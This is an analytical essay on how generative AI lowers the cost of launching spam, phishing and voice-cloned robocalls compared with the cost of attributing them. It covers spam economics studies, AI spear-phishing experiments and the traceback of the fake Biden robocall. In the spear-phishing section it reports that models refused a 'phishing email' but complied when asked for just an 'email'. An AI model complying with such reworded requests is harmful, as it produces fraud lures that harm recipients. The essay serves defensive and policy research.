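# The cost of launching anonymous AI-enabled abuse and the cost of finding who did it

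## What attribution is, who pays for it and why cheap generation matters

Attribution is the work of linking an abusive act to the person or organisation responsible for it, with enough confidence to act on the finding. The act may be a scam email, a telephone call in a cloned voice, a network of fake accounts or a break-in to a company's computers. The investigator usually starts with small pieces of evidence, such as an email address, a phone number or a line in a server's log, and has to use them to identify who was responsible. This takes money, staff time and legal process, and it often fails. The attribution cost is the total of these expenses, including those of failed attempts. The launch cost of a campaign is what the abuser spends on content, accounts, delivery and labour.

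Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, speech, images and computer code on request, has cut the launch cost. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) see this as the main danger of advanced AI in computer crime. They reviewed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Some stages of an attack, such as finding an unknown software flaw, used to take months of expert work, and that expense kept most people out. Automation removes this barrier, so they speak of a "cost collapse". The model they tested solved only 11 of 50 hacking challenges. That score is out of date by late 2026, but the argument about cost doesn't depend on it.

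Cheaper generation does not automatically make attribution cheaper. An investigator still needs records that some company holds, often a court order to get them, and sometimes help from a foreign police force. Governments and companies have responded with registries, disclosure rules, lawsuits and evidence-sharing agreements. Any of these could do some good without making it cheaper to find the person responsible, but people often confuse the two.

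### From the act to a sanction

An investigation starts with the act and traces it to the account that sent the message or opened the connection, then to the infrastructure behind the account (servers, domain names, telephone lines), and then to a person or organisation. The last step is a sanction that is actually carried out, such as a fine collected or a prison term served. An indictment of someone who stays out of reach identifies a person but does not lead to a sanction.

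*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes a case with most of these links. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike noticed the online handle "cpyy" recurring across a set of intrusions. Registration data tied the handle to a named man. The researcher then found pictures of an office on blogs and in an online photo album. Military hats and recognisable buildings were visible in them, and the researcher used these details to identify the address as the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. The attribution depended heavily on one registration record and on the man's carelessness with his photographs.

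Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree rather than a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve, and that confidence falls as the questions get broader. How the intruder got in is a technical question that investigators can often answer from log files. Working out who ordered the intrusion, and why, takes judgement and sources beyond the machine, so an investigator can be nearly certain about a server and still be guessing about who gave the order. The confidence needed depends on how the attribution will be used, since suspending an account requires less than sending someone to prison.

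Attribution also depends on how the abuser obtained the infrastructure. A hijacked computer leads back to an innocent owner, a rented server leads to a hosting company with registration details and logs, and equipment the abuser owns may reveal a physical location. Renting means going through an intermediary, and many of the remedies tried so far involve making intermediaries keep better records or hand them over sooner.

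Because each step depends on the ones before it, the probability of a sanction is a product:

*p* = *p*(account) × *p*(infrastructure) × *p*(person) × *p*(sanction carried out)

Each factor is the chance of completing that step once investigators have completed the earlier ones, and *p*(account) includes the chance that anybody investigates at all. With invented values of 80%, 60%, 30% and 25%, the product is 3.6%, far lower than any single factor. Raising *p*(account) from 80% to 100% lifts the product only to 4.5%, while doubling the chance of carrying out the sanction, from 25% to 50%, lifts it to 7.2%. If any step has no chance of success, the product is zero, however good the forensic work was.

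### The abuser's calculation

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offenders as people who commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. For a campaign of bulk messages, the expected profit comes to this:

*π* = *N* × *r* × *g* − *F* − *N* × *c* − *p* × *S*

Here *π* is the profit and *N* is the number of messages. The response rate *r* is the share of messages that produce a victim, and *g* is the gain per victim. *F* is the fixed cost of tools and preparation, and *c* is the cost per message. The last term multiplies *p*, the probability of a sanction from the chain above, by *S*, the sanction collected. *S* counts only what is collected, so it is close to zero when a court orders a payment of millions from someone with no assets within its reach.

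In an example with invented numbers, an operator sends 10,000 messages. Ten people fall for them (*r* = 0.1%) and lose $200 each, so the campaign takes in $2,000. The example omits the fixed cost and, for the moment, the sanction.

| | At $0.50 a message | At $0.01 a message |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from victims | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of sending | $5,000 | $100 |
| Profit before any sanction | −$3,000 | $1,900 |
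| Victims needed to break even | 25 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

At fifty cents a message, the campaign loses $3,000, so a sensible operator wouldn't start it. At one cent it earns $1,900, even though victims are no easier to fool and the police are just as effective. Measured phishing costs differ from these figures, but lower costs affect profit in the same way. The bottom row matters most for which kinds of abuse appear, because at one cent a message even a campaign that fools only one person in 20,000 covers its costs.

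If a court can collect $50,000 from the operator, the expected sanction is *p* × $50,000, where *p* is the chance that the operator is caught and made to pay. That exceeds the $1,900 profit only when *p* is above 3.8%. The invented chain gave 3.6%, so the campaign goes ahead. At fifty cents a message, the cost of sending was enough to deter the campaign whatever the value of *p*. Without that cost, deterrence depends entirely on *p*.

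The formula assumes that the operator is indifferent to risk and knows *p*, which real offenders know only roughly. It also makes *p* and *S* interchangeable, so doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of it. Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the probability of punishment affects the number of offences more than changing its severity. If they are right, the formula understates the value of attribution.

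### Why victims do not investigate

Suppose a campaign takes $200 from each of ten victims, and finding the operator costs $10,000. No single victim will spend that much, and it wouldn't make sense for all ten to share the cost, since they lost only $2,000 together. If the same operator runs 50 such campaigns, however, 500 people lose a total of $100,000, and the investigation is well worth its cost of $20 per victim.

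The 500 do not know one another, however, and nobody can tell that the 50 campaigns belong together until someone has done part of the attribution work. The money already lost is also mostly gone, whatever the investigation finds. The investigation mainly benefits the people the operator would otherwise have targeted next year, and they cannot contribute because they do not know who they are. Attribution is close to what economists call a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it, so each potential contributor does best when somebody else pays.

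Failed investigations raise the cost of identifying each operator. If only one $10,000 investigation in ten succeeds, each identification costs $100,000, as much as all 50 campaigns took in. The same is true of ordinary policing. Becker quotes figures for seven major American felonies in 1965 that put average public spending at about $500 per reported offence but about $2,000 per person arrested. The penalty also has to rise with the number of campaigns. An operator who has earned $95,000 from 50 campaigns and then pays a single sanction of $50,000 still keeps $45,000, even if the sanction was certain from the start.

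Organisations with their own investigators face a similar choice. Rid and Buchanan write that in "a world of many incidents and not enough investigators", how much anyone spends on finding the source often depends on the damage done or threatened. A company that sees no obvious harm may ignore an intrusion, or tighten its defences without looking for the culprit. This is reasonable for each company, but it benefits anyone who does a little harm to each of a great many people.

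When an investigator publishes the servers and malicious code behind an intrusion, administrators elsewhere can block them without paying for the inquiry. Rid and Buchanan think this may be the most important benefit of openness. They also describe a partial solution to the funding problem. Competing security companies sell this kind of information, and they produced nearly all the public evidence that Rid and Buchanan's article draws on. This market serves customers who can afford a subscription, but it does much less for a pensioner who has lost $200. Most often nobody takes up such a case, and otherwise it falls to the police or the bank.

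The example also understates the harm of abuse, because it sets the victims' loss equal to the operator's gain. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) reports that the WannaCry attack of 2017, which locked hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom, caused more than $4 billion in losses, while the attackers' Bitcoin address received only about $250,000. An investigation can therefore be well worth its cost to society even when the criminal earned little.

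### What a border adds

If an operator lives in one country, rents a server in another and collects the money through a bank in a third, police in a fourth country, where the victims live, have no powers in the other three. Their courts cannot simply order a foreign hosting company to open its files, and the law in that company's country may forbid it to release customer data without a local order. Each border adds a request that someone may refuse or ignore. Two such requests, each with a 50% chance of success, would cut the 3.6% in the invented chain to 0.9%.

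Cybercriminals often live in countries that protect them from their foreign victims, and the host government may even direct or influence them (Lohn, 2025, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*). *Honing Cyber Attribution* discusses states that delegate intrusions to outsiders to hide their own part, and gaps in international law make it even harder to bring these sponsors to justice. Still, a border doesn't guarantee safety. Murphy and Stone cite extradition treaties and the reach of American prosecutors, and give the example of an alleged Chinese cybercriminal who was arrested while travelling in Italy, though that arrest depended on his travel plans.

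### What AI does to abusers and investigators

AI changes nearly every term in the abuser's formula. It lowers *c*, it may raise *r* by fitting each message to its reader, and it lowers *F* by letting abusers subscribe to a tool instead of learning the skills themselves. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reports that FraudGPT, a chatbot for criminals, sold for $200 a month. AI's effect on *p* is harder to work out, because there are good arguments in both directions.

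One argument is that AI agents leave fewer of the human traces investigators have relied on, such as reused code, slips of language and working hours. In 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers whose control servers went quiet overnight, at weekends and over lunch, Shanghai time. An AI agent would not need those breaks. Lohn adds that if Russian and Chinese operators have the same model write their attack scripts, an investigator can learn little from a script about which of them used it, and that an attacker could ask for one in somebody else's style. Murphy and Stone expect weaker attribution to lead directly to more people willing to risk being caught.

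A rise in the number of offences can lower the chance of punishment even if each offence leaves as many traces as before. In Becker's simplest model, the output of police and courts is *p*, the probability of conviction, times the number of offences, so holding *p* steady as offences multiply costs more. If the budget does not grow, *p* has to fall. A unit that can see 36 cases through to a sanction manages 3.6% of 1,000 campaigns and 1.8% of 2,000, even if its investigators are just as competent and the criminals no cleverer. This seems the most robust of the pessimistic arguments, since it depends only on cheap launching and a fixed number of investigators.

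AI can also help with attribution, because much of the work is reading large amounts of dull material and noticing that two things match, which AI does well. Lohn expects it to help combine evidence from more sources, and notes that many clues survive even a fully automated attack, including the motive, who owned the infrastructure and the communications of whoever gave the orders. Faster attribution would also help in itself, because public anger fades over months or years and extradition may become harder.

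*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of the cost of identifying anonymous users. The researchers gave AI agents descriptions of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and direct identifiers removed, and asked the agents to search the web for the real people. The agents correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and about nine in ten of the names they offered were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6, including failed attempts. The same work might take a human investigator hours.

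That price does not carry over to fraud investigations. These users had linked their forum accounts to their professional profiles, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such users are much easier to identify than most. Given partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, the agents identified nine, as far as a manual check could establish. A scammer whose messages all come from a language model leaves no years of personal comments to search. The agents also provide only a name, and 25 of the names in the forum test were wrong. Such errors are much less tolerable in an arrest warrant than in an experiment. Abusers can also buy the same searches for the same few dollars and use them to pick victims.

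Theorists disagree about the overall balance between attack and defence. Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, an article for the computing association USENIX, accept that AI will bring in more cybercriminals and more kinds of crime, but suggest that it may narrow the attacker's advantage. In the classical picture, the attacker needs only one employee to click on a bad link, while the defender has to protect everybody. They reason that the attacker is already so well placed that further help adds little, while the same help is worth more to the defender.

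They present this idea about diminishing returns as a hypothesis, with experiments and formal models still to come. By the same reasoning, AI would help the attacker more in a well-defended organisation, where the defender has the advantage because an intruder must get past several checks in a row. Guo and colleagues reach the opposite overall conclusion for the short term, that AI helps attackers more. Their reason is that attackers can tolerate unreliable tools, because they lose almost nothing when an attempt fails and can try again, whereas a defender's mistake may shut down a working system or let an intruder in. Guo and colleagues think the balance could later shift towards defenders, partly through better-built software and partly through stiffer penalties for attackers the police catch.

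A company can become much better at blocking attacks without learning who sends them, so neither side of this dispute directly addresses attribution. The point about tolerance for error does apply to attribution, however, and it puts the investigator at a disadvantage. A spammer can tolerate being wrong 9,990 times in 10,000, an error rate at which no prosecution service could operate.

### A test for remedies

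A remedy lowers the attribution cost only if the same identifying task, such as finding the company that put an illegal call onto the telephone network or learning who holds a domain name, becomes cheaper, faster or more often successful. A police force that doubles its budget and identifies twice as many offenders has not lowered the cost of identifying each one. In Becker's analysis, a given amount of enforcement gets cheaper when wages and other input prices fall or when techniques such as fingerprinting and wiretapping improve. Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of attacks as statisticians track inflation, by repeatedly pricing a fixed basket of typical attacks. Tracing costs need to be measured on a fixed set of tasks too, or a run of easy cases will look like progress. Accuracy also has to hold up, because a method that is faster because it names the wrong people creates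 costs that these measures leave out.

Many useful measures fail this test. A fee for each new account raises the launch cost, and in the worked example a higher cost per message stopped the campaign without anyone identifying the operator. Disruption, which means stopping or hampering an operation, can also work without identifying the operator. Rid and Buchanan record that the operators behind two spying campaigns, Miniduke and Icefog, retreated in 2013 after the security company Kaspersky published reports that named neither a suspect nor a suspected country. Exposure only displaced another campaign, NetTraveler, whose operators moved their control servers to Hong Kong and carried on.

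Remedies are hardest to judge when they shift the cost of attribution from one party to another. If telephone companies have to verify every customer, a detective may get a name in an hour instead of a month, which saves the police money. The companies, however, will have to check millions of honest subscribers and will pass the cost on to them. Verification would make attribution faster, but it would lower the total cost only if the police saved more than the checks cost.

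## Email spam and AI-written phishing

Spam is unrequested bulk advertising, and for years outsiders could only guess whether it made money. Researchers in San Diego and Berkeley measured it in two studies, published in 2008 and 2011. The trade they describe no longer exists, but their methods, counting sales per message and tracing payments, are still useful for studying newer kinds of abuse.

### What spam earned

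For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers controlled by a criminal. Storm's master servers issued orders, its worker machines sent the spam, and its proxy machines relayed messages between them. Storm used any infected computer it could reach from the internet as a proxy, so the researchers infected eight machines of their own and waited for workers to connect. As orders passed through these machines, the researchers' software replaced the links in the spam with links to harmless copies of the advertised sites. The copies took no card details, but they recorded who visited and who tried to buy.

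The study covered 469 million messages. Almost 350 million of them advertised an online pharmacy, and over 26 days they brought 28 people to the point of buying, or one for every 12.5 million messages. The orders would have been worth $2,731.88. Kanich and colleagues estimated they had seen about 1.5% of the Storm botnet, so the whole botnet may have taken in about $7,000 a day. They warned against applying their sales rate to other campaigns.

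Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million messages at the time, so the pharmacy campaign would have cost about $28,000, ten times what it took in. Pharmacies also kept about half of each sale. To break even, a spammer therefore needed one sale in roughly 625,000 messages, twenty times the rate the researchers measured. They inferred that Storm's owners were sending the spam for themselves, at little more than the cost of a few programmers, and that their profit margin might be thin enough for new defences to hurt. Paper advertising cost at least $250 per thousand letters and drew a response from about 2% of recipients. Spam was so cheap to send that it could be profitable at a response rate more than 200,000 times lower.

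### The banks behind the spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest for a spammer to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam in 2010 and worked out which sales organisation was behind each site. They then placed more than 100 orders for medicines, herbal products, replica watches and software. For 76 of these, they obtained transaction records that identified the seller's bank.

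One order for tablets advertised by spam involved six countries. The link in the spam used a domain name from a Russian registrar. A computer in China directed the buyer's browser to a machine in Brazil, which displayed the shop, and the payment page was on a server in Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the tablets came from Chennai in India. An investigator following this trail to a person might have needed help from all six countries.

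Three banks, however, handled the payments for over 95% of the goods in the spam, and one of them, Azerigazbank in Baku, handled more than 60%. A single Russian registrar had supplied almost 40% of the domain names, but a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for under a dollar, whereas a new merchant account took days or weeks of paperwork. Levchenko and colleagues found no provider willing to open an account in less than five days, and they encountered only one new bank when they kept ordering for another four months.

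They proposed that American banks that issue credit cards should refuse certain kinds of payment to a short list of banks. With a modest number of test purchases, investigators could update the list faster than the sellers could find new banks. They would need to know which banks received the money, but not who the spammers were. Azerbaijani law would not matter because the refusal would happen in the United States.

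Owners of counterfeited brands tried a variant of this. They made test purchases, and their trade association, the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, passed their complaints to the card networks. Krebs on Security (2012), a news site about computer crime, reported that the sellers' merchant accounts generally fell out of use within a month of a complaint. Stefan Savage, who worked on both spam studies, told the site that the method "doesn't require a judge, a law-enforcement officer" or much technical skill. The sellers had little room to absorb the losses because their profit was only 16.3% of revenue, according to figures that Savage (2013) presented.

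The sellers adapted. McCoy (2016) describes payment processors that built systems to reject test purchases but accept real ones, and that shared blacklists with one another. Some online pharmacies began asking new customers for a scan of their driving licence, which also put off real buyers.

For the price of one order, a brand owner could learn which bank served an illegal seller, which completed the first link of the attribution chain, from the act to an account. Nobody needed to go further to disrupt the sellers, who lost accounts and sales but mostly stayed anonymous. Brand owners paid for this work because they had trademarks to protect.

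### Two experiments with AI-written phishing

The sender of a phishing message poses as someone the recipient trusts, to obtain a password, a payment or a click on a harmful link. The message advertises nothing an investigator could order, so a test purchase can't reveal which bank handles the sender's money. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, which used to be expensive because someone had to research each target.

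Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether AI could do this work. They recruited 101 people, mostly through university campuses and mailing lists. The participants expected "targeted marketing emails" and did not know that the researchers would record their clicks. A random draw put each of them in one of four groups:

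| Message | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, toned down until mail filters accepted it | 12% |
| Email by human experts | 54% |
| Email by an AI tool working alone | 54% |
| Email by the AI tool, with a person correcting it where needed | 56% |

With about 25 people in a group, one click moves the result by four percentage points, so the last three rows are effectively tied. The tool searched the web for each target, wrote a profile and composed the message. Its profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Doing the same job by hand for four targets took the researchers about 34 minutes per target. The tool cost about four cents per message in fees to AI companies. The companies' safeguards were easy to get around, since most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when asked for just an "email".

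In an earlier experiment by Heiding's group, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), phishing emails written by people still did better than those written by the AI model GPT-4, with click rates of up to 79% against 44%. The journal version of the newer experiment, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports on the same 101 participants, so it is not a replication.

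*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger field test, covering about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. The researchers' tool needed only an email address. It retrieved the first five search results for that address, then used freely available models on the researchers' own computers to turn them into a profile and a message, for about three cents. Generic phishing messages drew clicks from 3.9% of recipients, AI-personalised messages from 10.0%, and human-personalised messages from 24.2%.

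Both experiments found that AI-personalised emails work far better than generic ones, but their results differ on whether AI matches a skilled person. The human-written emails used for comparison probably explain part of the difference. Heiding's experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the human writers in the larger study tailored each message. Heiding's tool also had every target's university and field from the sign-up form. Czybik and colleagues regard their result as a conservative lower bound because they used ordinary models with little tuning. Models have improved a great deal since both experiments, so 10% is more likely to be too low than too high for a capable attacker today.

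Click rates also depend on the setting. Czybik and colleagues cite a trial with more than 36,000 recipients in which unpersonalised AI-written messages drew clicks from over 30% of staff at some smaller companies. Surveys are less informative because they record impressions. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated AI-written messages as comparatively unsuspicious, but the study did not test whether they would fall for one. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which asked people what they would do with a hypothetical message, points out that however easy a message is to write, it fails if it gets a detail of the recipient's workplace wrong.

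### The break-even point with measured costs

Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Their model omits the sanction from the general profit formula, splits the response rate into the chance of a click and the chance that a click leads to money, and counts the sender's working time as a cost at the local wage. The estimate depends heavily on this labor cost. They counted half an hour of work for every expert email, although all 25 recipients in the expert group received the same text, so the work came to just over a minute per recipient. They note, however, that one shared email would do worse with a large and varied audience.

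A calculation with the larger study's click rates gives a more modest estimate. The other figures come from Heiding and colleagues: a gain of $136 per victim, a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, and one cent per message for domain names, because a new domain costs about a dollar and mail filters start blocking it after about 100 messages. Their figure for the share of clicks that lead to money, 2.35%, is a guess borrowed from legitimate online marketing for want of anything better.

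| | Generic | Tailored by hand | Tailored by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per message | $0.01 | $3.11 | $0.05 |
| Share who click | 3.9% | 24.2% | 10.0% |
| Victims per 10,000 messages | 9 | 57 | 24 |
| Victims needed to break even | 1 in 13,600 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 2,720 |
| Profit per message | $0.11 | −$2.34 | $0.27 |
| Smallest gain per victim that covers the cost | $11 | $547 | $21 |

The last row shows which targets become worth attacking. A criminal who researches people by hand has to gain at least $547 from each victim, or about $3,400 at American wages, and so will concentrate on company finance departments and the well-off. With AI, the threshold falls to $21. If only 0.6% of clicks lead to money, the thresholds rise to about $2,140 and $83, but the ratio between them stays at about 26. Someone with $200 to lose used to be safe from individually researched attacks only because such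 attacks were unprofitable. Investigations are also least likely to be worth their cost for these victims.

On these assumptions, the first column shows that AI personalisation raises the profit from generic phishing from 11 cents per message to 27, a much smaller gain than the 50-fold claim. A spammer who already sends in bulk therefore a little more than doubles the profit, while someone who used to tailor messages by hand goes from a loss to a profit. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the tool takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, at a cost of $16,120, which an attacker earning 27 cents a message would recover after about 60,000 messages. Criminals who rent a ready-made kit avoid most of that expense.

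### The costs that remain

Williams goes much further in *Acting in Self-Defense*, an opinion piece for a computing magazine, writing that AI has "lowered the cost of sophisticated attacks to almost nothing". This is nearly true for the text of a message. O'Neill and Heiding (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Social Engineering Will Reshape the Cyber Threat Landscape*, put the saving for spear phishing at up to 99% at scale, and the table shows a 98% drop, from $3.11 to five cents. But a campaign also has to get past the filters and turn clicks into money.

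The table assumes that every message arrives. Each message costs five cents to send and is expected to bring in 32 cents if it arrives, so the AI campaign starts to lose money once filters stop more than about 84% of its mail. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceeded that rate, flagging 97.25% of 363 phishing emails. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, far too few to show that an office could rely on it. Attackers can also rewrite a message until it passes. Still, filtering may be the cheapest way to undo the savings from AI, and it works without identifying the sender.

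Cashing out is the least studied part of a phishing attack. The attacker earns nothing from a click until the victim enters a password or sends money, and must then move the money out of reach. Heiding and colleagues left the time this takes out of their model, and say their profit estimates are therefore probably too high. O'Neill and Heiding noted in May 2025 that AI tools could not yet handle several later steps of an attack, such as writing malicious software for a particular network. The tools can now do more of this work, but a stolen payment still has to pass through an account.

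The share of real phishing that uses AI is uncertain. Phishing reports to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but most of that period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the increase is weak evidence of AI use. Williams blames AI-written lures for much of a surge in ransomware attacks in 2025 but gives no count of them. Czybik and colleagues report that the security company Barracuda found spear phishing made up only 0.1% of phishing emails but had links to 66% of data breaches. Barracuda sells protection against such emails, and its figures don't separate AI-written messages from others. There is better evidence that some attackers use AI. O'Neill and Heiding cite a 2024 advisory in which Microsoft and OpenAI described early experiments by Russian, North Korean, Iranian and Chinese groups, and a later OpenAI report on real operations. Those cases come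 from accounts that the companies could observe, so they can't show what share of all phishing is AI-written.

A phisher can use AI without an account at an AI company. Czybik and colleagues generated their three-cent messages with models on their own machines. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, point out that local use leaves no cloud account or provider log for an investigator to request. AI companies are therefore a much less dependable source of records than the banks that the pharmacy spammers needed.

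### Anti-spam law and sender checks

The main American law against spam, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, relies largely on disclosure. Companies may send unrequested advertising if the technical sender information is accurate, the message gives a valid postal address and recipients can opt out. Companies that comply are easy to find, but criminals ignore the law. The Storm botnet was sending pharmacy spam from hijacked computers in 2008, more than four years after the Act took effect. The Act gives prosecutors an offence to charge and raises the possible sanction, but somebody has to find the spammer first. Levchenko and colleagues note that authorities with jurisdiction did shut down some sales programmes, but in 2010 their team still had to buy pills and watches to learn which banks the sellers used.

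Email originally let anyone write any address in the "From" line. Three sender authentication standards now help receivers detect forged addresses. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiver can check against a key the owner has published. DMARC connects these checks to the address the reader sees and lets the owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

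Where domain owners use these standards, an investigator can quickly establish whether a message came through the domain it names. This used to require reading through server records that the sender might have faked. Domain owners and mail companies pay to run the checks. However, the checks identify only a domain, and a phisher can buy a new one for a dollar and set up all three standards correctly. The message then passes as authentic mail from a domain whose owner the investigator doesn't know.

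Hijacked accounts are an even harder case. Zhang and colleagues observe that mail from a hijacked account can pass the sender checks, and that AI can imitate the owner's usual style, removing the odd phrasing that might have warned the recipient. The authentication correctly identifies the account, but this leads the investigator to its owner, who is another victim.

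## The fake Biden robocall and the system that traces calls

Phone callers can disguise where a call comes from, as senders of early email could. With the right software, they can make almost any number appear on the recipient's screen, which is known as spoofing. A call may also pass through half a dozen companies, each of which knows only which company handed it the call. American phone companies still have a system for tracing a call to its source, and regulators have added call signatures and a register of phone companies. In January 2024 investigators used this system on a robocall (an automated call that plays a recorded message) that used a clone of President Biden's voice.

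### A voice for $150

On the evening of Sunday 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call from what sounded like Biden. The voice urged them to "save your vote" for November and claimed that voting on Tuesday would only help Donald Trump. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was running a campaign to have voters write Biden's name on the ballot. A confused stranger rang that number at about 6:17 pm, and ten more calls had come in by 8 pm. The former chair left a dinner to deal with the problem and reported the calls to the state attorney general the next morning.

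Steve Kramer, a political consultant with decades of experience, was behind the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, reconstructed his preparations from emails, text messages and payment records. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician from New Orleans, at 8:57 on Saturday morning and had two versions of the recording by 10:13. The magician made them on the website of ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, and Kramer's father paid him $150 for the work.

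Kramer sent the recording to Voice Broadcasting, a company that calls lists of phone numbers and plays recorded messages. He also supplied a list of likely Democratic voters and the number to display on caller ID. The company placed 9,581 calls on Sunday evening, the last at 7:12 pm.

The voice cost 1.6 cents per call. The order does not give the price of the calls themselves, but the FCC's report to Congress, *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), puts wholesale rates to American mobile phones below one cent a minute. At that rate, 9,581 one-minute calls would have cost less than $96 to carry, though Voice Broadcasting presumably charged more. Fifty years earlier, at 25 to 50 cents a minute for long distance, the same calls would have cost between $2,400 and $4,800. Cheap calling had made mass robocalls affordable long before voice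 cloning, and AI made it possible to imitate the president's voice convincingly for $150 in a little over an hour.

### Seventeen days to a name

Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the call because it was spoofed. On Monday morning he texted the magician a link to a news article about the calls and the comment "shhhhhhh". By then the former chair had complained to the state. The FCC worked on the case with the New Hampshire and federal justice departments, a task force of 51 state and territorial attorneys general, and the Industry Traceback Group, which phone companies run to find the origin of suspicious calls.

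The traceback group answered a subpoena on 31 January, ten days after the calls. It had traced several of them to Lingo Telecom, the originating provider, or first phone company in the call's path. Lingo had identified the customer that sent it the calls as Life Corporation. On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying such traffic and announced that other phone companies could block Lingo entirely if it did not act within 48 hours. New Hampshire and the task force sent Life demands to stop on the same day.

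On 7 February Life answered a subpoena. It said that Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, had made the calls with Life's equipment, and named Kramer as the client. Life also handed over emails in which Kramer specified the time of the calls, the list of voters and the false number.

Investigators therefore had documents naming Kramer 17 days after the calls. NBC News published the magician's account on 23 February, 16 days after that, and Kramer admitted responsibility on 26 February. The FCC wrote its order in September, so it can't show how quickly staff read Life's files, but the dates make clear that investigators didn't need journalists or a confession to find him. The later evidence mattered because the law against spoofing requires proof of intent. Kramer told investigators on 29 February that choosing the former chair's number was "a deliberate move".

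ElevenLabs had almost no part in finding Kramer. The FCC cited the NBC report and an audio analysis by the security company Pindrop to establish that ElevenLabs' software had produced the voice. The trace followed the calls through the phone companies, and it would have reached Kramer the same way if the magician had cloned the voice on his own computer, because anyone who makes thousands of calls has to get them onto the telephone network.

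Kramer was also unusually easy to find. Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting kept records and produced them when asked. He had used his own name and ordinary email, and his father had paid through the payment app Venmo. The investigation still took several public agencies and at least four subpoena responses, two of them from Kramer and the magician in March. That effort was justified for a presidential primary but rarely would be for an ordinary scam call.

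### How a traceback works

USTelecom, a trade association of phone and broadband companies, founded the Industry Traceback Group in 2015. The TRACED Act of 2019, an American law against illegal robocalls, gave this kind of work official status, and the FCC chose the group as the country's single traceback body in July 2020. A trace proceeds as follows:

1. Someone credible supplies an example of a suspicious call. It may be a phone company, an enforcement agency or a business that scammers impersonate. Call-blocking services such as YouMail also pass on voicemails that their customers have flagged. The group's staff check that the call looks fraudulent, abusive or unlawful.
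2. Staff enter the call in an online portal and notify the phone company whose customer received it.
3. That company searches its records for the company that handed it the call and enters the name in the portal.
4. The group asks the newly named company the same question. Each move from one company to the one before it is a hop.
5. The trace ends when it reaches the originating provider, or when the trail goes dead. The originating provider can often identify the customer who placed the call.
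6. The group may then refer the case to the FCC, the Justice Department or a state attorney general.

A false caller ID does not prevent tracing, because the companies follow their records of who handed the call to whom. According to USTelecom's *For Government Agencies*, typical traces have four or more hops and some have nine or ten, across several countries.

The system mainly reduces the legal work of tracing a call. Investigators used to send a separate subpoena to every company along the path, and they could not draft the next one until the previous company had answered. Now the phone companies answer the group directly, and an agency can get the results from the group with a single subpoena. The FCC also requires every domestic phone company to answer a traceback request within 24 hours, under a rule described in *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication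 Trust Anchor*. The rule took effect on 8 January 2024, 13 days before the New Hampshire calls.

Phone companies bear much of the expense. The group's *Combatting Illegal Robocalls* (2021) lists more than 40 supporting companies, with AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon in the top tier. Any other company on a call's path has to spend staff time on the search, and the group may charge a business that requests a trace of calls made in its name. Traceback therefore shifts part of the cost from the police to the phone companies. It also removes work, because nobody has to draft, serve and answer a subpoena at every hop.

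### Three months or 24 hours

Supporters of traceback often cite a trace that took less than 24 hours but would otherwise have needed four subpoenas and two to three months. The example comes from the FCC's report to Congress of 23 December 2020, which describes "a recent case" with four links between the originating provider and the recipient's phone company. The Free State Foundation's *Report Reviews Industry Traceback Group's Efforts Against Unwanted Robocalls* (2021) reproduces the passage.

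The 24 hours was measured, but the two to three months is the FCC's estimate of how long the same trace would have taken by subpoena. In the passage, the FCC doesn't name the case or explain how it chose it, and an agency reporting to Congress on its own programme has reason to pick a favourable example. The FCC's December 2022 report repeated most of the passage but left out this example.

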